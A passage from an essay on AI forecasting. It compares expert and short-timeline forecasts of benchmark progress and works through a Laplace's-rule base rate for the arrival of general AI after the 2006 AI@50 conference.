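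In spring 2026 the best model could complete software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half, with an 80 per cent success rate. The panel also forecast what this time would be at the end of the year, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

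People who expected general AI soon did better on at least some questions of this kind. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half the group expected human-level machines by 2030, and the group's median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability were mostly accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise reports that forecasters with short timelines were about right on benchmarks for 2025. They underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. Their accuracy on one-year benchmark forecasts suggests that they were not simply carried away by enthusiasm, though it doesn't show that their dates for general AI are right.

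Mainstream researchers overestimated progress on some milestones that had come due by 2023 and underestimated it on others. Their later errors were mostly underestimates, at least for work done with text, code and mathematics. This is some evidence of a bias towards caution in the 2020s, but much weaker evidence of one in the 1990s, when people who expected little progress towards general AI were right for at least the next fifteen years.

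### What a base rate would have said

Somebody at AI@50 who distrusted every expert could have used the field's record alone. Researchers had been trying for fifty years, from 1956 to 2006, without success. Under Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, the chance of success in the fifty-first year is 1/52, so the chance of another failure is 51/52. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the next is 52/53, and so on. The chance that all of the next 25 years fail is

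(51/52) × (52/53) × … × (75/76) = 51/76, or about 67 per cent.

The chance of success by 2031 is therefore 1 − 51/76, or about 33 per cent. Under the rule, the chance does not reach 50 per cent until 2057.

A one in three chance is too low to justify telling people to expect general AI soon, but far too high to ignore. The figure also depends on treating every year as an equally good attempt. If the 25 years after 2006 contained three times as much effort as the previous fifty, they would count as 150 years at the old rate, and the chance of success would rise to 75 per cent. Someone who agreed with Moravec that early computers were far too weak might start counting in 2000, which would leave only six failures by 2006 and give a 78 per cent chance of success in the next 25 years.

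The rule can't support "never" either, because it assumes that success is possible. It starts by treating every yearly chance of success between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero. If somebody in 1956 had instead given a 50 per cent chance that general AI was impossible, and otherwise reasoned in the same way, they would have been 98 per cent sure of it after fifty failures. Nearly all of that confidence would have come from their initial assumption, which no number of failed years could justify.

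Still, the rule roughly shows how pessimistic a person would be who knew only that AI had not yet succeeded. The voters at AI@50 were more pessimistic than that, since 19 per cent of them expected success within fifty years and the rule gives it a chance of about 50 per cent, though the wording of their question may explain the difference. The most-cited authors were less pessimistic than the rule, because their even-odds date in 2013 was 2050 and the rule's was by then 2071.
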